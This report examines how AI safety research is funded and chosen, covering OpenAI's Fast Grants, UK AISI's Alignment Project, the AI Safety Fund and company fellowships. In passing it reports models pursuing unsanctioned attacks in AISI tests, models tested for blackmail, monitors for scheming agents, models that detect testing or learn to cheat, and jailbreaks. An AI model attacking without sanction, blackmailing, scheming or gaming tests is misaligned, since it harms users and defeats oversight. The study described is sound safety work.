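When a company chooses which research to fund, how much it narrows the research depends on how differently academics would have chosen. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful comparison. It draws on 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, with authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six US universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University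 of Washington).

The researchers used an OpenAI model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability (795 academic and 383 corporate) and sort them into eight categories. For most of the analysis, they divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions.

The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, while research on ethics and bias was far more prominent at the universities. Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for risks that appear once people use a product, such as misinformation, persuasion, false answers, and errors in medicine or finance. Papers that mentioned these risks made up only 4 percent of the companies' generative AI papers and 6 percent of the universities'.

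Overall, the universities published about 2.3 times as many generative AI papers as the companies, but the ratio varied greatly by subject. The universities published 53 papers on misinformation, compared with the companies' 8. On accuracy, which includes hallucinations and coding errors, they published 28, compared with the companies' 24. This fits the idea that companies study faults their customers notice, although the counts are small and come from simple keyword searches.

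The Fast Grants resemble the corporate side of this comparison. Every direction OpenAI named concerns a model's training, internals or behavior, and none concerns a product's effects on its users. Strauss and colleagues consider such neglect a serious failing, but someone who thinks future superhuman systems pose the worst danger could defend it as a sound priority. The study measures how attention differs but cannot show who is right about the risks.

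The study also can't isolate the effect of company money, because it compares authors' employers, not their funders. If OpenAI pays for a paper at Berkeley, the paper counts as academic. Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Stanford are in the sample and also received the nonprofit's three largest superalignment grants, so company grants could make academic research more like corporate research without this showing up in the comparison. Most of the papers probably predate any results from those grants, though, which limits how much they could have affected the comparison.

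Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and a philosophy focused on existential risk, which they say spread through the companies and later reached academia. Money may therefore not be the main cause, and philanthropists who share this philosophy might choose many of the same topics.

Companies can also set the research agenda through citations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the six universities. Academics who want their work to matter to other researchers therefore have a reason to build on the companies' research, even if no company funds them. Refusing company grants would remove only some of the companies' influence over what universities study.

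### What survived the end of the Superalignment team

OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, days after Sutskever and Leike left. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Dissolves Its Existential AI Risk Team*, which cites Wired, other groups at the company took over the team's work, and co-founder John Schulman was to lead research on the risks of more powerful models. Fortune reported that Schulman and Burns had also left by late August. So at least three of the 18 people credited on the grants announcement had left within about eight months of the launch.

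If OpenAI answered applicants on time, it chose the projects by mid-March, about two months before it dissolved the team. The projects could run for up to two years. OpenAI had already failed to give the team the share of computing power it had promised, according to Fortune (2024).

The outside researchers seem to have fared better. Oxford announced its grant in November 2024, six months after the team ended, and described the research as still to come. The nonprofit's filing lists $4.93 million in superalignment grants for 2024, but doesn't show which payments came before May and which after. OpenAI evidently honored at least some of the awards, and probably most, but nobody outside the company can be sure without an account of all 50.

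OpenAI had said it hoped to continue the graduate fellowship if the first year went well, but no second round appears to have followed. When a company loses an internal team, grant recipients' relationships with that team are much harder to preserve than payments already promised. The promised office hours depended on researchers who were leaving, and recipients also lost the people most likely to understand their results and argue for renewing their grants.

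OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted about ten months. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*, OpenAI dissolved its AGI Readiness team in October 2024 and disbanded Mission Alignment, the successor to Superalignment, in February 2026 after 16 months. Neither Superalignment nor its successor lasted as long as a two-year grant. OpenAI's newer Safety Fellowship again pays outsiders to work on safety, but a researcher planning several years ahead would have good reason to also look for other funding.

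A company's specialist team can judge technical proposals that a general grants office might not understand, and it can decide quickly. But the company loses its team members' judgment when they leave. It could keep more of that judgment by committing several years of funding in advance and using outside reviewers who stay when its staff change.

### Other grants that companies select themselves

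OpenAI has funded other subjects through other programs. Kindora's list includes $333,333 to Duke University for research on AI and morality, and several grants of about $100,000 for projects on democratic input into AI. These came before the superalignment grants and are much further from the Superalignment team's agenda. A single company can therefore fund fairly varied research if it selects grants through different programs.

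Some of OpenAI's support recurs. It gave the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, $333,333 in each of two consecutive years. It also has a cybersecurity grant program, for which it reviews applications as they arrive and excludes offensive security projects, and it accepts unsolicited applications to its Researcher Access Program. Standing programs like these are less likely to end after one round, but OpenAI still decides who receives support and can change the rules.

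In August 2026, OpenAI announced awards for 14 policy projects on the economic and social effects of AI. The projects will share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for OpenAI's models, according to *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (Chalfant, 2026). The cash averages about $71,000 per project, less than the minimum Fast Grant. OpenAI invited submissions earlier in the year in one of its own policy documents and selected the winners itself. It is unclear whether it will repeat the call.

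The recipients span the political spectrum. The conservative American Enterprise Institute will study disruption of the US workforce with the liberal Urban Institute, and the Progressive Policy Institute will design a new system of benefits for workers. The Tax Foundation, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and organizations in Europe, Brazil, Singapore and South Korea also won awards.

This group is more varied than the Fast Grants recipients, but most of the projects Chalfant describes are about how society should adapt to AI rather than AI safety research. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, presented them as ways to spread AI's benefits. Even a politically varied group of recipients may include no one who asks whether OpenAI should build or release a particular system.

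Microsoft has selected outside projects through its Accelerate Foundation Models Research program. One paper it supported, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), also received funding from Open Philanthropy, the Spanish government and the European Union. OpenAI gave the research team access to several models, while Meta and DeepSeek supplied model weights. With so many contributors, it is very hard to tell which of them, if any, influenced the choice of topic.

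## Who chooses the research when governments and joint funds spend the money

A frontier AI company that wants to pay for outside research without choosing it can give the money to a fund that someone else runs. OpenAI did this when it granted $7.5 million to the Alignment Project. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), launched that fund in July 2025 to support alignment and control research worldwide. The companies' own AI Safety Fund also began with an outside manager but no longer has one. Governments also run other safety grants, mostly without company money.

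### Who pays for the Alignment Project

The fund started with a little over £15 million. New partners then added £12 million, bringing the total to £27 million, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The fund now has 16 backers. Six are public bodies or close to government: AISI itself, its Canadian and Australian counterparts, the Canadian research organization CIFAR, and two British funders, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Four are companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS). The other six are philanthropic or venture funders, including Schmidt Sciences.

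OpenAI's grant was worth about £5.6 million, or 21 percent of the fund and almost half of the new money. The announcement gives no sums for Anthropic or Microsoft, so the companies' full share is unknown. AWS offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, according to CIFAR. With the full £5 million, AWS and OpenAI would together provide 39 percent of the total support if the £27 million includes the credits, or 33 percent if the credits are additional. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported at the launch that Anthropic would also supply computing.

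### From 800 applications to 60 grants

Applicants had until September 10, 2025 to submit an expression of interest. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed 500 words for the problem and its solution, 500 for the planned results and 200 for the budget. AISI first checked that applicants were eligible. Its "research sponsors", specialists it assigns to projects, then judged each proposal on relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness in practice, and the team's ability to deliver, and a proposal had to pass on all five.

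AISI shortlisted 101 of the more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Each shortlisted team spent three or four weeks improving its proposal with a research sponsor, who could comment on its scope, methods and budget. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), sponsors could not sit on the final assessment panel because they might favor the proposals they had helped to write. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and 60 won grants.

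| Stage | Proposals remaining | Share of previous stage | Who assessed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expression of interest | 800+ | | |
| Shortlist | 101 | about 13% | AISI's research sponsors |
| Award | 60 | 59% | Expert reviewers and a moderation board |

About 7.5 percent of applicants succeeded, roughly four times the rate for OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants. But the independent reviewers saw only the proposals that AISI's own specialists had let through. Most rejections came at that first stage, which AISI planned to complete in a week. If it kept to that plan, it handled more than 110 proposals a day, a faster pace than OpenAI's. The final panel was a check on AISI's enthusiasm for a project, but it could not consider an unusual idea that a sponsor had turned down in September.

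AISI also wrote the research agenda. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* explains that the most detailed parts reflected what AISI's own teams and collaborators had already worked on. Many of the alignment questions were therefore about scalable oversight, especially debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge find the truth. OpenAI had also listed scalable oversight as a priority for its Fast Grants. AISI told applicants that more detail did not mean a topic was more important, and that it would fund work outside its list. For more ideas, it pointed them to lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the nonprofit Redwood Research. A government fund can therefore pass on some of the companies' agenda without any company asking it to.

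AISI says seven expert advisers guide the fund's direction. They include Zico Kolter, who sits on OpenAI's board; Sydney Levine, a visiting research scientist at Google DeepMind; and Yoshua Bengio, who founded LawZero, a nonprofit that won one of the 60 grants. AISI said it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage, and nothing suggests that Bengio helped assess LawZero's proposal. But AI safety is a small field, and the people best qualified to advise a fund often want money from it. AISI could settle doubts about conflicts of interest by publishing who withdrew from which decisions.

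### What the fund chose

Some of the grants went to people a lab's safety team would probably not have thought of, such as Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, economists who work on mechanism design and information design. Mechanism design is the study of how to write rules that lead self-interested participants to a good outcome, as in an auction. Information design concerns what each participant gets to know.

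Bergemann, Morris and their colleagues will model how an AI system adapts to its users' preferences over time and what trade-offs this creates. They will also study what they call memory design. The designer of an AI system can decide what the system remembers and forgets, which nobody can do with a human employee, so there may be ways to shape its behavior that economists have never had to consider. The project is meant to help both policymakers and developers.

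Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. Many different settings of those numbers can produce a strong model, and today's optimizers make it hard to predict which one training will reach. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an alternative, Energy Conserving Descent, whose behavior follows a known probability distribution. In principle, researchers could use it to estimate how likely training is to end in a given kind of solution, and shift the odds toward aligned ones. The team will test whether this works at a meaningful scale, and whether a change to the model's design speeds up training, which a company would want for reasons other than safety.

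The frontier AI companies are mostly trying to build systems that act on their own. LawZero is developing an alternative called "Scientist AI", in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible.

These are the kind of "uncorrelated" bets that OpenAI said it wanted. However, AISI chose the three projects to show the range of its grants, so they are weak evidence of what a typical grant funds. Other recipients are working on problems that the companies plainly care about. The ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen, Germany, will use its grant to pay five full-time researchers for two years to study whether models can detect when they are being tested. At the Canadian institute Amii, Linglong Kong will look for ways to correct models that learn to cheat, and Bei Jiang will use statistics to find failures too rare for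 ordinary tests to catch.

The fund's scope also limits how far its grants can differ from a company's. Its two core questions are how to prevent AI systems from taking dangerous actions and how to build systems that don't attempt them. Governance research was eligible if it addressed those questions, but a study of how chatbots spread misinformation would have been unlikely to qualify. The Alignment Project seems to have broadened the research methods more than the range of risks studied. That may be the right choice for a fund focused on alignment, but it leaves most of the gap that Strauss and colleagues found between company and university research.

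### Can OpenAI's money influence the selection?

The first round's dates support OpenAI's statement that its grant did not influence selection. Full proposals were due in October 2025 and decisions in November. OpenAI announced its grant the following February, after the ELLIS Institute had already announced its award. The average grant is about £450,000, so OpenAI's £5.6 million would pay for about 12 of the 60 projects. That is the best estimate of what OpenAI's money achieved, assuming that AISI could not have raised it elsewhere.

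The rules are looser than OpenAI's statement might suggest. AISI's *How to apply* states that after the independent panel has assessed a full proposal, each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria". Anthropic was a backer before applications opened, so it could have done this in the first round, and OpenAI could in a later one. It is unclear whether any company has.

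There are ordinary reasons for such a rule. Canada's contribution was only for Canadian research, and a venture fund that takes a stake in a startup has to judge whether it is a good investment. But neither reason applies to a frontier AI company that gives money for research, and the fund would be better protected from such companies' influence if AISI did not let them score projects. Publishing which funders scored which projects would help less, but it would still be much better than nothing.

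The same problem arises after the award. AISI's own funding agreement is standard and non-negotiable, but other funders may set different terms. When applicants asked whether they would need approval to publish, AISI answered that any restrictions would depend on the project and the source of the money. So two researchers in the same program might face different publishing restrictions because they have different funders. Recipients own what they invent, but must give the Alignment Project a free, worldwide license that it can pass on to others.

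Even with a perfect firewall, a company would still choose whether to give to the fund. When OpenAI contributed, AISI already had what OpenAI called a "large pool of proposals that have undergone expert review". OpenAI could have judged the fund by its agenda, its advisers and perhaps its shortlist before it paid. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe companies that fund congenial scientists and then leave them alone, and a company could treat whole funds the same way. A fund that expected this might avoid projects that would put off its next contributor. This pressure would be lower if companies committed money for several years, before anyone knew who would win grants.

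### The second round

When AISI announced the grants, it said applications for the next round would open in summer 2026. The government repeated this in DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By August, AISI had replaced the statement in *The Alignment Project* with a notice that a similar program was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to run other academic grants.

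AISI gave no reason. It may have run out of money, because the notice says the first round awarded more than £27 million, which was the whole fund. In that case, the money from OpenAI and the other new partners went into a larger first round, and none was left for a second. Some of the 700 or more rejected applicants may have spent months preparing to try again.

It is too early to judge the research. AISI recommended that projects last 6 to 24 months, and the ELLIS Institute's will run until about 2028. The ELLIS team plans to release its tests and code openly. As of late October 2026, AISI had posted nothing on its blog about a second round or about results from the 60 projects.

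### The AI Safety Fund loses its outside manager

The AI Safety Fund has received more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropists including Schmidt Sciences, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' association, took over the fund in 2025 because the Meridian Institute, which had managed it, was closing.

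In December 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients of more than $5 million in grants. They were chosen from over 100 proposals, so at most 11 percent succeeded. Apollo Research will build monitors to detect AI agents that scheme against their users, and SecureBio will test whether agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. Morgan State University will compare how people perform in cybersecurity work with and without AI tools. Many of the other projects also concern biological or cyber threats.

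It is unclear who selected these projects. The Forum credits a "rigorous review process" but names no reviewers. The fund called for proposals in late 2024, while Meridian was in charge, and the Forum announced the winners after Meridian left, so either organization could have made the final decisions.

The change of manager need not have altered these safeguards, since the Forum could keep the same outside reviewers and rules. But while Meridian ran the fund, a company that disliked a proposal would have had to persuade an organization it didn't control. Now it can speak to the staff of its own association, who have much more to lose by refusing because the company helps to pay for their work.

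Several things still protect the recipients. The companies have already paid in their money, so they can't threaten to withhold it. The philanthropists would presumably object to interference. The members are also rivals, and Google has no reason to let OpenAI steer a shared fund toward the topics OpenAI prefers. But pooling does little about preferences that all the companies share. If all four would rather not pay for research on binding limits to frontier AI, none of them will complain that the fund neglects it.

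The Forum has already narrowed the fund's purpose, saying the remaining money will go to "narrowly-scoped research projects" that address urgent bottlenecks. That could be a sensible use of a small balance, but it also means that an association of AI companies now decides what the bottlenecks are.

The fund's independence depended on a single nonprofit surviving. A government institute is less likely to close for lack of money, which is one reason to prefer the Alignment Project's design. A company fund could get some of the same protection by naming a second outside manager in advance.

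### Grants from public money

Britain has the most programs of this kind. AISI's first was the Systemic AI Safety Grants, run with the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, both parts of UKRI, according to AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024). The grants fund research on how to protect systems such as financial markets, healthcare and transport as they come to rely on AI. AISI opened applications in October 2024 and announced 20 winners the following April. Each could receive up to £200,000, according to AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience*, so the program cost at most £4 million. This research is closer to the real-world harms that Strauss and colleagues thought companies neglected than to the work a lab would fund to improve its own models.

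The next was the £5 million Challenge Fund, for problems such as AI misuse and attacks on AI systems. It opened in March 2025 and closed that August, according to Contracts Finder (2025), the government's database of tenders. AISI's *Grants* asked for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". Few funders ask applicants so directly whether their work would happen without the grant, though applicants have an incentive to say it would not.

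ARIA, which backs the Alignment Project, announced a much larger program of its own in 2024, the £59 million Safeguarded AI program. A September 2026 copy of ARIA's *Funded projects* lists funding as open. The program employs specialists in category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, and in formal verification, which uses proofs to show that a system meets its specification. The AI Safety Fund's first round excluded this sort of theoretical work.

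Canada took part in the Alignment Project through CIFAR, which promised up to $1 million for Canadian researchers. Four won grants. The two at Amii each received $165,000 for one year, with an option for a second, according to Amii (2026). If the other two received the same, Canada spent $660,000 on the first year.

In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) ran Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a program of about $20 million with calls for proposals in 2023 and 2024. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, paid for part of it, while NSF ran the review. Open Philanthropy therefore funded research that a third party selected, as OpenAI does in the Alignment Project.

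| Program | Money | Dates | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded AI (ARIA) | £59 million | Announced 2024 | Funding open in September 2026 |
| Alignment Project (AISI and partners) | £27 million | Opened July 2025, awards February 2026 | Closed, similar program unlikely in 2026 |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (NSF) | About $20 million | Calls in 2023 and 2024 | Both calls closed |
| AI Safety Fund (companies and philanthropists) | Over $10 million | Began 2023, latest awards December 2025 | Remaining money for narrow projects |
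| Challenge Fund (AISI) | £5 million | March to August 2025 | Closed |
| Systemic AI Safety Grants (AISI) | Up to £4 million | Opened October 2024, awards April 2025 | Closed |
| Canada's part of the Alignment Project (CIFAR) | Up to $1 million | Awards February 2026 | One-year projects under way |

These sums are large by the standards of philanthropy. Transformer, whose main funder is Open Philanthropy, calculated that Open Philanthropy gave about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The Alignment Project's £27 million (about $36 million) is three times as much, although it covers up to two years of work. The fund is small compared with the companies' own spending. A rough estimate puts the computing used by Anthropic's safety teams in the first half of 2026 at about $270 million, more than seven times the value of the entire fund.

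### How independent is a government?

Governments have no models to sell, but their grants come with slow and rigid procedures. AISI planned to give its decisions in November 2025 but announced the awards three months late, though some recipients may have heard earlier. It normally pays monthly in arrears, after recipients report on their milestones, so a small nonprofit with no savings may have to borrow to pay salaries. Lead applicants need an employment contract with a host organization, which rules out most doctoral students. OpenAI's Fast Grants promised a quicker answer and asked much less of recipients.

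Company money isn't always fast. The AI Safety Fund announced its winners about a year after its calls for proposals. AISI offered to match independent researchers with a host and, in exceptional cases, to pay in advance. Some of the delay allowed for a second set of reviewers, which the Fast Grants may not have had. The paperwork still favors universities over small new groups.

AISI's reliance on the companies is a more serious problem. OpenAI and Anthropic help fund its grants, and both work with it voluntarily on the security of their models. AISI signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026, three months after Microsoft joined the Alignment Project. It has also recruited senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A company that felt badly treated could withdraw its money and its cooperation, and the cooperation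 would be much harder to replace.

So far, this has not stopped AISI from publishing bad news about its funders. In September 2026, seven months after OpenAI's grant, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activity in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. In October it examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned attack during one of AISI's own tests. These reports are strong evidence against the idea that companies can prevent criticism by contributing. But AISI's staff wrote them, with a government behind the institute, and a grant recipient who needs another grant has less protection. The reports are also about model behavior. A study of whether a company's leaders ignored their own safety rules would be a harder test of independence from funders, and the Alignment Project's scope includes no call for one.

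Political priorities can shift too. The AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in early 2025. In *UK Gov Launches £5M Challenge Fund to Strengthen AI Security*, Turner reports that the Challenge Fund, the institute's first grant program under the new name, concentrated on national security and public confidence. British ministers also defend alignment research as a way to get more people to use AI. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, called trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption" when he welcomed OpenAI's money. A government that wants faster adoption has its own reasons to prefer research that makes AI look manageable. A finding that hospitals should wait five years before adopting AI would disappoint such a government as much as it would disappoint a lab.

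AISI remained interested in the more speculative dangers after its change of name, though, and several months later it launched the Alignment Project, by far its largest grant program. Governments are also responsible for public safety in a way that companies aren't, and voters can remove them. Politics does the most damage between one program and the next. The US government repurposed its safety institute within two years. Britain's second round disappeared in about six months, without any scandal or change of government, so a researcher who hires staff on a public grant would be wise to have another funder in mind.

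## Where fellows of company programs work afterwards

A fellowship can affect where someone works long after the money stops, because it pays them for a few months, often while they are deciding what to do next. Grants, by contrast, usually fund projects by people who already have jobs. Anthropic, whose program is the best documented at a frontier AI company, has hired more than a third of its past fellows.

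### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic announced its fellows program in late 2024 as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people, starting in March 2025. The program now runs several four-month cohorts a year. Anthropic says more than 200 fellows have taken part.

Applicants must be fluent in Python and free to work full-time, but they don't need a PhD, published papers or experience in machine learning. For the cohorts that started in May and July 2026, Constellation managed the applications and interviews as Anthropic's "official recruiting partner". Applicants went through reference checks, technical tests, interviews and a research discussion. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) describes Constellation as a nonprofit that supports AI safety research. Constellation also runs the Berkeley office where many of the fellows work.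 Others work from London or remotely.

Anthropic's mentors then pitch project ideas, and each fellow picks one and develops it with the mentor. Anthropic therefore selects both the fellows and the questions they can choose from. Projects have to fit the company's research priorities and are meant to produce a public result, such as a paper. Fellows are not Anthropic employees, and they mostly use open models and public interfaces.

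The January 2026 list of potential mentors for Anthropic's fellows includes Jan Leike and Collin Burns, who both worked on OpenAI's Fast Grants.

Anthropic's fellows need permission to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, and the company does not sponsor visas for them. This rule excludes many potential applicants from a program that wants a broader pool of researchers. The Alignment Project, by contrast, drew applications from 42 countries.

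Anthropic pays its fellows generously. It offered the May and July 2026 cohorts $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month for computing. Over four months, each fellow would get about $65,000 in stipend and $60,000 in computing, a total of $125,000 before benefits, office space and mentors' time. OpenAI's Fast Grants offered graduate students $150,000 for a whole year.

At the 2026 rates, 200 fellows would cost about $25 million, two and a half times the Fast Grants budget and about two thirds of the Alignment Project's. The actual cost is probably different, since the first cohort stayed longer and Anthropic may have paid its fellows at a different rate. But the program is clearly one of the larger sources of money for safety research by people outside the companies, if fellows count as outside.

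### Who benefits from the research

Three projects show how differently the results can serve the sponsor and everyone else.

Alex Cloud, Minh Le and their colleagues discovered what they call subliminal learning. They had a "teacher" model whose answers favored owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a "student" model on them. The student's answers came to favor owls too, although nothing in the data mentioned owls. Misaligned behavior can spread in the same way, even after strict filtering of the data. The effect occurs only when the teacher and student share a base model.

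This finding is useful to any developer that trains one model on another's output. It is also somewhat awkward for the companies, because the risk falls on developers that use their own model to write training data for a related model. Anthropic gains from knowing this, but no more than its rivals do.

The fellows Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski worked on a project that produced an open-source version of Anthropic's method for drawing attribution graphs, which partly reveal the internal steps by which a model arrives at an answer. Researchers can use it to trace these steps in the models it supports, change the strength of one internal feature and see whether the answer changes. Outsiders can do this without a company's permission, which reduces their access dependence. The tool may slightly increase their agenda dependence, since people tend to study what their tools let them study,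 and this one follows Anthropic's approach to interpretability.

Another fellow worked on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, and developed ways to block a whole class of dangerous ones after seeing only a handful of examples. According to Anthropic, these methods became a key component of its ASL-3 safeguards, the stricter protections it uses for models that could do serious harm. The public benefits if fewer people can misuse Claude, and other developers can copy a published technique. But for roughly the price of a fellowship, Anthropic also got part of a product it needed.

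A company might have paid for the jailbreak work anyway because it needed the result. Projects like the other two are stronger evidence that the program contributes to the field. Fellows have also found $4.6 million worth of vulnerabilities in blockchain contracts and tested models from several companies for blackmail and other harmful behavior. The projects are varied, and some reflect badly on AI developers in general. But they are all about what models do rather than how Anthropic decides what to build or release.

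### What the hiring figures mean

Anthropic has published several sets of results, which are hard to compare.

| Where the figure appeared | Research output | Jobs at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Safety listing, January 2026 | Over 80% produced papers | Over 40% received a full-time offer |
| Program announcement, autumn 2026 | Over 65% published work | Over 35% of past fellows joined |
| Machine learning listing for January 2027 | Over 80% produced papers in one earlier cohort | 25–50% received a full-time offer |

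Few cohorts can have finished by January 2026, so the figures in the first row mostly describe the original cohort. Both rates then appear to have fallen as the program grew, but they may not have. The 65 percent seems to include fellows who are still in the program or have only just left, and papers often appear months after the work ends. "Published" may also be a stricter test than "produced". If 40 percent of fellows receive a job offer and seven in eight accept, 35 percent join, so the two job figures could describe the same rate.

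The range of 25 to 50 percent probably reflects differences between cohorts. Even 25 percent is high for a program that Anthropic introduced as a way to expand the pool of researchers.

The number hired is also uncertain because Anthropic does not say how many of the 200 belong to past cohorts. If between 100 and 200 do, Anthropic has hired at least 35 to 70 of them. Even if McAleese's count of 40 safety staff at Anthropic was too low, the fellowship is evidently a major source of the company's safety researchers.

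In its January fellowship listing, Anthropic includes interest in a full-time job there among the signs that an applicant may be a good fit, and suggests that strong performance as a fellow may show that someone would suit the company. For Anthropic, the fellowship is therefore partly a four-month job trial. Career dependence begins before the fellowship starts, because applicants who never want to work at a lab have reason to think they are less welcome.

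The high hiring rate is partly a result of this selection. A program that looks for people who want to join Anthropic will have many fellows who do, whatever happens during the four months. Some would have applied for a job there directly without the program.

Anthropic adds that it has helped "many more" fellows into full-time safety work at other organizations, but it doesn't say how many, which is the figure most relevant to the field outside the frontier companies. If 35 percent joined Anthropic, the share doing safety work elsewhere could be anything from a few percent to 65 percent. The company presumably knows where most of its former fellows went, and could publish how many went to Anthropic, another frontier company, safety work outside those companies, or anything else.

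### Fellowships beyond safety

In 2026 Anthropic extended the program to other kinds of work. A careers notice from the University of Southern California's engineering school (USC Viterbi, 2026) lists five tracks: AI safety, AI security, machine learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy at the Anthropic Institute.

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding good results. An "environment" is a set of such tasks and a way to score them. The projects Anthropic suggests for this track include building environments that "improve Claude models at capabilities that are within your domain of expertise" and building environments for safety-related tasks. The systems track includes work such as simulating the specialized chips that run AI models.

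By the company's own description, the first of these projects is capability research. It makes Claude better at something, and any benefit to safety is indirect. Others, such as a project to better understand generalization, could advance either capabilities or safety. According to WFH.team's copy of the listing, *Anthropic Fellows Program, ML Systems & Reinforcement Learning*, these tracks are meant to "foster AI research and engineering talent", a more general aim than the safety program's goal of accelerating AI safety research. The tracks and the safety program offer the same weekly stipend and computing budget.

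The shared office for these tracks is in San Francisco, where Anthropic has its headquarters, and people apply directly through the listing. The January safety listing directed applicants to Constellation. The newer fellows may therefore have less contact with people outside the company.

A company can legitimately pay people to learn how to build its products, but if Anthropic reports a single total for all its fellows, readers may take it as a measure of support for safety research. The autumn announcement, which concerns the safety program, describes the people hired as working full-time on AI safety. But it is unclear whether the 200 fellows include anyone from the newer tracks, and this will matter more as those tracks grow.

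### The OpenAI Safety Fellowship

OpenAI (2026) announced its own fellowship on April 6, 2026. The pilot runs from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027. Fellows work with OpenAI mentors and receive a monthly stipend and computing support, including API credits, but they don't have access to internal systems. OpenAI expects each fellow to produce something substantial by the end, such as a paper, a benchmark or a dataset.

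OpenAI's priorities are somewhat wider than Anthropic's and include ethics and privacy-preserving methods as well as evaluation, robustness, the oversight of AI agents and severe misuse. OpenAI also invites social scientists and specialists in human-computer interaction. These fields are closer to those that Strauss and colleagues found more often at universities than at companies. The announcement mentions developing "the next generation of talent" but not jobs at OpenAI.

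Constellation also hosts these fellows and takes applicants' questions. Fellows of both companies can therefore work in the same Berkeley building, where they may hear about jobs at many organizations besides their sponsor. Both programs also depend on this one nonprofit and would suffer if it shut down, as the AI Safety Fund's first manager did.

Critics mostly objected to the timing. The Next Web reported that OpenAI posted about the fellowship on social media hours after The New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Farrow himself pointed out the timing. He and Marantz reported on the dissolved safety teams and wrote that OpenAI no longer listed safety among its most significant activities in its tax filings. When they asked to interview researchers working on existential safety, a company representative replied, "What do you mean by existential safety?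 That's not, like, a thing."

OpenAI probably didn't create the fellowship in response to the article, since it must have needed some weeks to arrange an office, mentors and an application process with Constellation. It could still have chosen the day of the announcement knowing that the article was coming. Either way, the timing is weak evidence of whether the research will be good.

The Next Web's other, more serious criticism is that the fellowship has outsiders work on safety from outside OpenAI instead of rebuilding the company's own safety teams. Fellows cannot do the work of a permanent safety team, because they leave in February and are not inside the company, where a team can at least argue against a release. They might also depend on whichever safety researchers remain at OpenAI to supervise them, but most should keep the same mentor throughout because the fellowship lasts only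 five months.

OpenAI planned to notify successful applicants by July 25. It does not seem to have announced who they are, or how many, and nothing will be known about their later jobs until 2027.

### MATS, a philanthropic program with company mentors

MATS has trained more safety researchers than either company. It began with a pilot of about five people and had taught more than 500 by 2026. MATS describes the program as philanthropically funded, so comparing it with the company programs is one way to see how fellows' later work differs when the funding doesn't come from a company.

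Company employees who mentor in MATS help decide who receives a philanthropist's money and what that person works on. MATS recruits mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as well as from nonprofits and government bodies such as METR, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort. After two rounds of screening, partly by language models, about 600 went on to apply to particular "streams", each led by one or more mentors. The mentors ranked the applicants to their streams, and MATS made about 120 offers.

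In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, MATS co-director Ryan Kidd spoke of applying to "Ethan Perez and the Anthropic Megastream". Perez is also on the list of potential mentors for Anthropic's own fellows. Someone could do much the same research under him in either MATS or Anthropic's program, though Anthropic would pay considerably more.

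| | Anthropic safety fellows (2026) | MATS (summer 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main funding | Anthropic | Philanthropists |
| Length | 4 months | 12 weeks |
| Stipend per week | $3,850 | $1,250, plus housing, meals and travel |
| Computing budget | About $60,000 | $12,000 |
| Mentors | Mainly Anthropic staff | Companies, nonprofits and government |
| Reported destinations | Over 35% joined Anthropic | About 80% in AI safety or security, at any employer |

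The difference in pay matters to the people both programs want to recruit. A software engineer with a mortgage may be able to afford four months at Anthropic but not three months at MATS. Philanthropists could raise the MATS stipend, but the same money would then train fewer people.

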